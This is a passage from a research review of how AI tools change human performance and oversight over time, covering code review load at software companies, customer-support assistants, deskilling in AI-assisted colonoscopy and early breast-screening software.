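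Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as continuing with the tool if they used it on at least 5 of their first 14 days. Engineers who had been merging two or more pull requests a week had 31% higher odds of continuing than those who had merged none. Those who had already used Copilot inside their code editor had up to 83% higher odds of trying the new tool but 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing with it. They had a familiar alternative to go back to. Because these figures cover only two weeks, they do not show who was still using the tool in month four.

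Changes in who is using the tool affect any curve of performance over time. If the less enthusiastic users leave in the first two weeks, the average among those who remain will rise even if nobody improves. If reluctant users join later, the average can fall. In an earlier study, He and other colleagues found that open-source projects sped up after adopting Cursor but lost the gain by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the average may have fallen as adoption spread from keen early users to marginal ones.

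At Microsoft, engineers who used either tool in the first full week of January merged 24% more pull requests after that than a model predicted they would have without it. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain did not clearly fade, but it did not grow as the gain at He's company had. Microsoft engineers had used other forms of Copilot for years, so they may have had less to learn. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot CLI, and they did not measure the quality of the extra code or how carefully anyone reviewed it.

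### Where the extra code went

At the company with the doubling target, the monthly number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high in April 2026 as in early 2025. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Most of the other human reviews were silent approvals, in which the reviewer accepts the change without writing anything.

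These percentages don't show how much the number of pull requests grew. Applying them to that growth gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests that developers opened in early 2025.

| Type of human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The attention each person gave to review stayed about the same while the amount of code needing review tripled, and nine times as many pull requests now got no human review.

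He and colleagues could not see how long reviewers spent reading, so a silent approval may have followed a careful review that found nothing wrong. Other evidence suggests that many reviewers have become less thorough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company. One interviewee said of the people submitting code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Among survey respondents who could compare, 47% said they fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before AI-written code, while 19% said less often.

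Habit may play a part alongside workload. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in open-source projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the share ending in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code did not rise over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was warranted. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, which Yu and colleagues think looks more like habit.

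At He's company, the cutoff for the slowest tenth of pull requests rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours from first commit to merging or closing, then fell in early 2026. Among pull requests with a written human review, the same cutoff peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. The overall recovery could therefore be mistaken for reviewers adapting. The company recovered its speed by letting more code bypass human reviewers, not through faster reviewing, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically.

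### Whether automated review was an adequate substitute

The company's quality figures showed no sign of trouble. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. Reverts, in which someone undoes an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. These figures are what we would expect if AI reviewers were catching the problems that people used to catch.

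Direct tests of AI reviewers offer partial support. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to review the original changes in 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, without telling them that each contained a bug people later confirmed and fixed. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people had found only after merging.

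The second figure is a strong argument for automated review, since the original human reviewers had missed all of those bugs. But the company's records end before Opus 5 was released. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7%, and the company's automated reviewers must have run on models of about that age or older. Agents also did up to 25.5% worse on private company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the system. They did worse on larger changes too, and the company's changes had nearly doubled in length.

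Adding the human reviewers' catches to the best agent's raised the total to 82.1%, so the humans were still finding bugs that the agent missed. They were also much better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs. Replacing them would therefore change which problems get through, even if the total stayed the same. Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that mentoring is also being lost, which a bot cannot make up for by finding more bugs. Of the respondents, 62% agreed that review now feels less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed.

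Meta, the owner of Facebook, has deliberately replaced human review for some code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes by May 2026. Developers reverted the changes it handled a third as often as others, and those changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of this gap comes from which changes the system handles. A model predicts which changes will cause incidents, and by default a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. An automated source of changes can lose its eligibility if it causes an incident. Meta's results show that automated review can work for changes chosen in advance as low-risk and monitored afterwards. They provide little evidence about a company where a third of all pull requests go without human review because reviewers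 have run out of time.

Automated review may not reduce reviewers' workload. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing, but those who used it for review did not find it easier to keep up. One reason may be that easier review attracts more code. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that projects adopting GitHub's Copilot reviewer received about 8% more pull requests from people and 5% more from bots. The increase from people was a spike in the first month that later disappeared, so an early measurement would have overstated the lasting effect.

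### Whether the measures could see the damage

Alternatively, the flat quality figures may have missed the harm. The revert rate is a particularly weak measure when output is growing. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts fell by about a fifth as a share of pull requests, but users of the software had 40% more of them to run into. Reverts also capture only mistakes bad enough to undo a whole change. Developers fix most bugs with a further change, which doesn't affect the revert rate.

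Bug fixes did rise faster than output. They grew 2.6 times per developer, and their share of pull requests rose from roughly one in seven to one in five. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced, so they checked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seemed to be busier in general rather than cleaning up after the AI. This is fair evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but He and colleagues looked only at fixes by the same developer within two weeks, so they would have missed a bug that a colleague or customer found in the fourth month.

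Studies that follow code for longer have more worrying, though mixed, results. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects for up to a year. Developers changed or removed AI agents' lines about as often as human-written ones, but did so to fix a fault 46% more often. Agents' code also received more maintenance in projects that merged more code without review, with an increase of about 6% for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges.

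If the same relationship held inside He's company, the 21-point rise in pull requests without human review would be associated with about 13% more maintenance on AI-written code. This is a loose extrapolation, because projects that skip review may be careless in other ways and automated review may have made up some of the difference. But that much extra maintenance would be expensive over several years and would barely show up in a monthly revert rate.

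Other researchers have found that AI-written code is little or no worse than human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted code from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human code, and code from Devin, another agent, about 1.3 times as often. Three other agents showed no clear difference from humans. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found no systematic increase in defects in AI-written changes, yet bug fixes became a larger share of the work in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code. As at He's company, that could mean there were more bugs or only that bugs became easier to fix. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between studies to whether researchers count whole pull requests, files or single lines.

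Asking developers for their impressions would not have settled the matter either. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined two years of activity logs from 800 developers. Those who used AI wrote and deleted far more code, but developers in a separate survey reported little change in their work apart from being more productive.

On this evidence, a sudden collapse in quality at the company is unlikely, but a slow build-up of faults is quite possible. He and colleagues measured how many pull requests people looked at and how often they commented, which are only rough measures of oversight quality. The company's repositories keep old versions of the code, so experienced engineers could still re-review a random sample of changes from before and after June 2025 and count the faults that the original reviewers, human or automated, missed.

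## Customer-support agents who improved soon after the tool arrived

The developers in the previous section got faster as soon as they used AI, but their tools were also changing. Customer support is a steadier case. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by chat at a large software company and its contractors. Those who received an AI assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and most of the gain came in the first month.

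The data are from 2020 and 2021, and the assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's. The size of the gain may therefore be different with newer tools.

### How the company introduced the assistant

The company sells business software to small American firms, and most of its support agents worked in the Philippines. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, mostly spent working out what was wrong. The assistant followed the conversation and suggested replies or linked to the company's technical documentation. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them. The developers had trained the assistant on past chats and their outcomes, giving extra weight to the best performers' chats. When it had too little data on a topic, it suggested nothing.

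Each worker took a three-hour online course before getting access. Only two people taught the course, so members of the same team started in different months. In an average team, the share with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore make the same kind of comparison as He and colleagues.

Managers did not choose at random who got the assistant first. Workers who eventually got it had been solving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Comparing workers with their own past performance removes that lasting difference, but not any tendency for managers to pick people who were about to improve. The estimated gain was larger when Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used the date each team first got access. The company had also run a small randomised pilot, but it adds little evidence because the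 researchers did not know who had been in its control group.

### The first months

The main estimate is that agents solved 0.30 more problems per hour with the tool, on a base of 1.97. The working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), reported a gain of nearly 14%. The newer estimators that shrank the gain at the company in He's study gave gains of between 0.22 and 0.58 problems per hour here, so it is more certain that agents improved than by how much.

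Nearly all of the improvement was in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction barely changed.

The gain grew slightly in the second month and then held steady until the data ended, five months after introduction. So the immediate effect was large and positive, and the habituation effect was small. The monthly averages are unlikely to hide a slow first week, because individual records show that chats were 4.1 minutes shorter in the week the assistant arrived, 4.8 minutes shorter two weeks later and 3.5 minutes shorter after twelve weeks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had only monthly data on whether workers solved the problems, so they could have missed a few days of worse answers.

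The developers also updated the assistant, at most once a month. Agents who started later, on a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who had started early, so the updates probably mattered little.

### Newcomers and top performers

How much a worker gained depended heavily on how long they had been in the job.

| Time in the job when the assistant arrived | Extra problems solved per hour |
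|---|---|
| Less than 1 month | 0.71 |
| 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| More than 12 months | 0.03 |

Skill mattered in much the same way. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, and the most skilled fifth showed no clear change.

New hires solved about 1.8 problems an hour, with or without the assistant. Those without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 an hour, while those who had it from the start took two months. The assistant shortened the time new hires needed to learn the job.

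METR's developers were in the opposite position, because they knew their code better than the AI did. Even within customer support, the time saved fell from about 14% on the topics a worker had seen least often to 10% on those they had seen most often.

The most skilled workers solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems once they had the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. These declines were unlikely to be due to chance. A manager watching only the average gain of 15% would have missed them, so they may well be a masked error.

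A larger trial found a similar split. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave about half of 5,940 fairly new support agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Over four weeks in early 2024, access made chats 1.1% shorter and slightly raised customer ratings. But ratings fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings, and their customers came back with the same problem slightly more often.

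Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once. The workers took longer to reply in the later stages of a chat, after the assistant had done its part, and seemed to spend more of that time in other chats. The evidence for this shift to other chats is weak, because the overall increase in time away could be due to chance. Neither study reports whether the losses among top performers shrank with practice, so we can't tell whether the harm was temporary or lasting.

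### Learning from the tool or leaning on it

Workers at the software company followed 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average, counting those they typed out in similar words. The share rose over time, mainly among workers who had been sceptical. The third who followed the fewest suggestions at first began below 20% and increased their rate by more than half by the fifth month. Workers with over a year in the job started at 30% and those with under three months at 37%, but the two groups converged by the fifth month.

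Agents' growing use of the assistant could be calibrated reliance, with sceptics discovering that its suggestions were good. But the most skilled workers increased their use as fast as everyone else, although the assistant was slightly lowering the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some may have accepted adequate suggestions to save the effort of writing better replies. That could harm later versions of the assistant, which learn from the best workers' chats, though the researchers saw no decline during the study.

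Occasional software outages showed how people worked when the assistant suddenly stopped. The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours and did not affect everyone. The researchers compared the length of workers' chats during outages with the length of their chats before they had the assistant. This comes close to measuring whether using the assistant improved or eroded their skills, and the result pointed to improvement, with chats during outages roughly 15% to 25% shorter. There was little sign of this in the first month, but six or seven weeks after the assistant was introduced, chats during outages were about eight minutes shorter. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

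Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the workers had learned something lasting. I'd put less weight on it than they do.

The estimates vary widely from week to week, and by the twelfth week the improvement was about two minutes, which could be chance. In this comparison, chats had already shortened by about two minutes over ten weeks before the assistant arrived, so part of the later gain may be that trend continuing. Shorter chats also do not necessarily mean that more problems were solved. The outages are decent evidence that three months with the tool did not leave workers helpless without it, but only weak evidence that it taught them much. Researchers have asked the same question about doctors who perform colonoscopies without their usual AI.

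### Using AI to train the staff

Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a European financial company that in 2023 gave an AI tool to the trainers of its call-centre staff, not to the staff themselves. Each team's trainer met every worker for 30 to 60 minutes about once a fortnight. Trainers used to pick three calls per worker to discuss. The tool analysed every call, recording its topic, hold time and habits such as filler words. Trainers decided what to pass on, and sometimes showed workers the tool's charts of their progress.

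Two of the five teams switched to the new training in May and two in July, while the fifth waited until November. Across 147 workers and nearly 188,000 calls, the average call in the switching teams became about 60 seconds shorter in the first month, and the reduction grew to about 120 seconds over the next three months.

Part of that growth may come from ordinary experience. The comparison group contained many veterans, while the teams that switched had more newcomers, who would have become faster anyway. Fouarge and colleagues' preferred estimate of the average effect, which adjusts for time in the job, is 61 seconds, or about 9%, compared with 92 seconds without the adjustment. Because the company introduced the training to whole teams, and there were only five, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported margins.

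Newcomers again improved the most. Calls became 17% shorter among workers with up to four months in the job and 7% shorter among the rest. Newcomers also put customers on hold less, especially on topics they had found difficult. Longer-serving workers used fewer filler and hedging words, though trainers coached them with the same tool that counted those words. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, but customers rated only about 7% of calls.

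### Why no dip appeared

None of these studies varied the work to test what prevents an early dip, so any explanation rests on comparing them with cases like METR's first trial, where developers lost time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. The support tools offered suggestions without being asked, and workers could dismiss bad ones almost immediately. At Alibaba, workers took an average of six to eight seconds to use or reject a suggestion.

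Support agents also got far more practice than METR's developers. With the assistant, they handled an average of 188 chats a month, or about nine per working day, while the developers did eight or nine AI tasks each in the whole trial. If it takes a few dozen attempts to get used to a tool, a support agent would reach that number within a week.

Workers can quickly see from customers' replies whether a suggested phrase was well received. But this feedback is incomplete because a customer can leave happy and return two days later with the same problem. At Alibaba, access to the assistant improved ratings but did not change the share of customers who came back within three days, which was 38% overall. Workers there may have been learning what pleases customers faster than what solves their problems.

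The software company's assistant could also help newcomers pick up habits that usually take months to learn, because its suggestions drew on the best workers' conversations. It made no suggestions on topics it had little information about. The financial company's staff had no new tool to learn, since only their trainers used the AI. A dip in performance seems more likely where tasks are long, feedback is slow and operators already have more expertise than the system provides.

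### Whether anyone caught the wrong suggestions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues recorded how often workers followed the assistant's suggestions but not whether the suggestions were right, so their study cannot show how well workers oversaw the tool. A worker who ignored 62% of suggestions may have been filtering out the bad ones or ignoring good and bad alike. The share of problems solved is only an indirect check, and the contractors did not record it consistently. Figures for problems solved per hour cover just over half of the monthly records. Fouarge and colleagues do not measure how often the tool they studied mislabelled a call, or whether trainers noticed.

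The Alibaba trial comes closest to an answer. Ni and colleagues checked whether the problem each suggestion assumed matched the category the worker recorded at the end of the chat. The lowest-rated fifth of workers used 40.4% of matching suggestions and 37.0% of mismatched ones, compared with 19.7% and 15.5% for the highest-rated fifth. The lowest-rated workers thus rejected 63% of mismatched suggestions, but this is weak evidence of vigilance because they also rejected 60% of matching ones.

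A mismatch is a rough sign of an error. A suggestion could have been right when it appeared if the customer raised a second problem later. A worker who accepted a wrong diagnosis may also have recorded it as the final category, making the error look like a match. Even so, gaps of three or four points suggest that workers were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and the best were hardly better at it than the weakest.

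Over the four weeks, Alibaba's workers used the assistant more and more. The increase came from suggestions they sent unchanged, while the share they edited first stayed about the same. They may have been learning to trust a good tool or checking it less, and the average ratings would have looked fine either way. The day after the trial ended, Alibaba gave the assistant to all its support agents, including the top performers. None of the three companies replaced its support staff with the AI during these studies, so the results provide little evidence about cases like the bank, discussed later, that cut jobs and then reversed the cuts.

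## Colonoscopy: doctors' detection with the AI and after it is switched off

At four Polish centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced. After they began using AI on some days, they found such growths in 22.4% of colonoscopies on the days without it.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing it back out. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, and removes any they find. The AI analyses the live video and draws a coloured box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. Some systems also play a sound. The doctor decides whether the box marks a real polyp and what to do about it.

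Clinics usually judge colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The extra adenomas doctors find with AI may matter less, because many are tiny. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancers or deaths.

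### Gains in trials, little gain in early routine use

*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. Detection was about 15% higher with GI Genius, a widely used system, and 26% higher with ENDO-AID, the system used in the Polish centres. These are relative gains, so a doctor who finds adenomas in 30% of examinations would find them in about 34.5% with GI Genius.

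Early studies of GI Genius in ordinary practice did not find this. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) followed 24 Stanford doctors who had the system for three months. Their detection rate was 41.8% in 619 examinations beforehand and 40.1% in 619 during the trial. The rate also changed little at Stanford's other units, which had no AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Aided Colonoscopy Does Not Increase Adenoma Detection Rate* (Levy and colleagues, 2022) found that detection at a large Israeli centre fell from 35.2% in the six months before the system arrived to 30.3% in the six months after. The two periods covered 2,175 and 1,969 examinations (HealthDay, 2022).

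The same system did better in a much larger study. Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, gave it to randomly selected hospitals and clinics run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the system and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* in GI & Hepatology News.

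The studies disagree partly because of their size. The odds of finding an adenoma rose by 22% at the veterans' facilities. At Stanford, Ladabaum and colleagues estimated a change of +14% after adjusting for the other units, but the interval ran from −17% to +56%, so their trial was too small to rule out a gain as large as the veterans' facilities saw. The fall in the Israeli study was too large to be due to chance, but that study had no comparison group, so something else that changed during the year may have contributed.

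### Whether doctors needed more time with the system

Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed and interviewed the Stanford doctors. Some thought three months had been too short to get the most out of the system, and a three-month average could hide an early dip. But everyone who answered found the system easy to use, and 80% said they had received enough training. In Israel, the detection rate was also lower over six months.

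Not every doctor gets used to the AI with time. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors about their use of such systems. Mid-career doctors said that after a considerable period of adaptation they could ignore false alarms and consult the boxes selectively. Most late-career doctors had stopped using the system, and several tried it again every few months but still found it disruptive. The pattern by career stage is tentative because the study included so few doctors, and at the veterans' facilities the gain did not depend on how long ago a doctor had qualified.

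Doctors at Stanford used the system in 97.2% of eligible examinations, so switching it off cannot explain the result there. But they may have paid it little attention. Of those surveyed, 57% had muted the sound, and some may have dismissed correct boxes as false alarms. Ladabaum and colleagues were more worried that doctors had unconsciously become less thorough in exposing the lining of the bowel, trusting the AI to catch what they missed. The AI can only mark what the camera shows, so a polyp behind a fold stays hidden. The best-performing third of the Stanford doctors found this explanation more convincing than their colleagues did. In Israel, examinations with the AI took 22 minutes rather than 24, according to Medical Xpress (2022), which would fit a less careful inspection. At Stanford, the length of examinations did not change.

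Doctors in randomised trials may also look more carefully than usual, because they know they are testing a promising technology and can see when it is on. This probably explains some of the gap between the veterans' relative gain of about 10% and the 15% gain in the pooled trials. But some randomised trials have found little benefit too. In Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Taiwanese doctors who already had high detection rates did no worse with AI, but improved clearly in only one subgroup of patients. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, highly experienced German doctors had no measurable gain.

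The doctors' impressions of the AI's effect were unreliable, as those of METR's developers had been. Before Watkins and colleagues told them the results, 43% of the Stanford doctors who answered believed the AI had improved their overall performance. Afterwards, 62% said the results surprised them.

### Detection on the days without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI after they had begun using it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI system ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the system switched itself on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

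The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI was introduced with three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction, to give doctors time to get used to it.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

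The 6.0 percentage point fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. It is an estimate of the skilling effect, except that it compares the doctors with their own earlier performance rather than with colleagues who never had the tool.

A trial that started after the AI's introduction would have measured a gain of about three percentage points from using it, from 22.4% to 25.3%, which is small enough to be chance. But even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas slightly less often than they had without it before the introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that many randomised trials have overstated the AI's benefit in this way, because doctors in those trials also did examinations without AI and may have done them worse than usual. This is the carry-over problem of trials that randomise single decisions. Carry-over cannot explain the veterans' result, because the comparison facilities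 there did not receive the system.

Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of ability, because the figures imply only about 40 AI-assisted examinations per doctor in the period analysed, very few to undo 27 years of practice. If attention is the cause, their detection might also recover quickly.

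### Objections to the Polish study

The study had no comparison centre that never introduced AI, so any other change over that winter could have caused the fall in detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists general trends, changes in the patients and the season as possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they kept the study period short to limit such effects, and that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI.

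The most serious objection is that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, even excluding the first 100 at each centre. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have inspected each patient more quickly, but the researchers had no data on how long inspections took. They acknowledge that the increase may have affected their results.

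The patients also differed after the AI was introduced. Their median age was 59 rather than 62, which would lower detection, but 45% were men rather than 38%, which would raise it, since men have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were still 31% lower than before the introduction. Detection also fell within every category of reason for the examination, though no single fall was statistically significant. These results reasonably address the differences the centres recorded, but the centres had no recorded reason for examining more than a third of the patients. People from a waiting list may have been healthier in unrecorded ways.

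Detection rates fell most among the doctors and centres that started with the highest rates. The centre with the highest initial rate fell about 12 points from 39.7%. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. If some of the high early rates were partly luck, they would have fallen anyway through regression to the mean. The best performers may also have had more skill to lose. Budzyń and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their data cannot separate them.

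Even if the fall is real, it may have only a modest effect on patients. Doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations both before and after. They seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths, though the study was too small to detect a modest rise in missed advanced ones.

The result surprised Romańczyk, who told Fortune (2025) that he suspected over-reliance on AI. In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the study with a reply from three of its authors, who described their work as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect was real. One of the letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argued that doctors may simply be moving their effort to other parts of the examination,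 such as exposing the lining better. That would make sense while the AI is on, but it does not explain why doctors would find fewer adenomas when it is off.

### What happened when doctors gave up the AI

The closest test so far comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had GI Genius, while they used it, and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure does not require a laboratory to confirm that a polyp is an adenoma.

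| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors clearly improved while they had the AI. After it was switched off, Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found no statistically significant change from the starting point in either group, and so neither deskilling nor lasting learning.

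This is moderately reassuring about doctors who stop using AI altogether, but it does not contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, when it presumably influenced their habits most. The Norwegian figures average over months without it, which could hide a short-lived fall in detection. Pedersen and colleagues suggest for this reason that deskilling may be temporary. Their experienced doctors also got no benefit from the AI, and may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian figures also exclude polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have been missing many of those.

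The effect on the less experienced doctors is harder to judge because they were still learning. The last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, and practice over that time should have improved their detection. Using the AI could have weakened their detection and cancelled that improvement. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2026), ran at a single centre from 2021 to 2023. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. They add that three years of ordinary experience could have had the same effect. A British study, King's College Hospital NHS Trust's *Nationwide Study of Artificial Intelligence in Adenoma Detection for Colonoscopy*,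 is designed to compare detection before, during and after the use of AI at several hospitals.

### How a better rate with AI can hide a worse one without it

A clinic that uses AI in nearly every examination sees only how well the doctor and the AI perform together, which can improve while the doctor's own performance gets worse.

Suppose that 100 polyps appear on a doctor's screen. Before the AI arrives, the doctor spots 75 of them. The AI marks 80 and misses 20. If the doctor accepts every correct box and still spots three-quarters of the polyps the AI misses, they catch 15 of those 20, for a total of 95. If after a year the doctor can spot only half of the polyps unaided, they catch 10 of the 20, for a total of 90. In the clinic's records, 90 is still a large improvement on the original 75. This masks a fall in oversight quality, the share of the AI's misses that the doctor catches, from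 75% to 50%, and a doubling of missed polyps from 5 to 10.

If the AI breaks down, this doctor will find 50 polyps where they once found 75. Rare outages barely change the clinic's average because they affect few patients, but those patients get a worse examination than they would have had before the clinic bought the system.

Missed flags do harm even when the AI is working, because a doctor who waits for the AI to draw a box will miss whatever it misses. This is a form of automation bias in which the error comes from a missing alert. It matters most for growths that the AI is bad at finding, which may include sessile serrated lesions. These are often flat and can also become cancer. The veterans' facilities found more adenomas with the AI but no more of these lesions.

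Withdrawing the AI affects every examination at once. Stanford returned its devices after three months, and doctors also lose the AI when they move to hospitals without it. An editorial on the veterans' study, described by Calafiore (2026) in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warned that the AI might become a crutch for trainees, hiding a lack of skill until it is removed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found some evidence against this. Doctors who had trained with AI later did better in independent work than those who had trained without it, but the study covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records.

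Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit detection with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. A hospital would have to pool many doctors' results to learn much from these audits. If one doctor finds adenomas in 30 of 100 unaided examinations, their true rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 39%, a range too wide to detect a fall of six points.

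Large health systems have enough patients to test whether using the AI erodes doctors' unaided detection. The Veterans Health Administration decided, partly because of its own study, to buy the AI for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that deskilling among experienced doctors remains an open question. The rollout removes the comparison facilities that could have helped answer it. But switching the AI off for a randomly chosen 1% of examinations would provide about 2,400 unaided ones a year, more than the whole Polish comparison included.

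## Breast screening: when a learning period was offered as the explanation

Breast screening had software like the colonoscopy AI about twenty years earlier. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), a program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). In 2007 a large study found that radiologists read mammograms less accurately with CAD than without it. Defenders of the software replied that the radiologists were still learning to use it. Later studies followed CAD for long enough to test this explanation and did not support it.

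### What CAD was supposed to add

The FDA required radiologists to read each mammogram unaided before they looked at CAD's marks. They then decided which marks deserved attention, and they were not supposed to drop their own finding because CAD had not marked it. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, describes an early trial by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists recorded a verdict before and after seeing the marks. They found 41 of 49 cancers by themselves and the other eight with CAD, an increase of 19.5%. The share of women they called back for further tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

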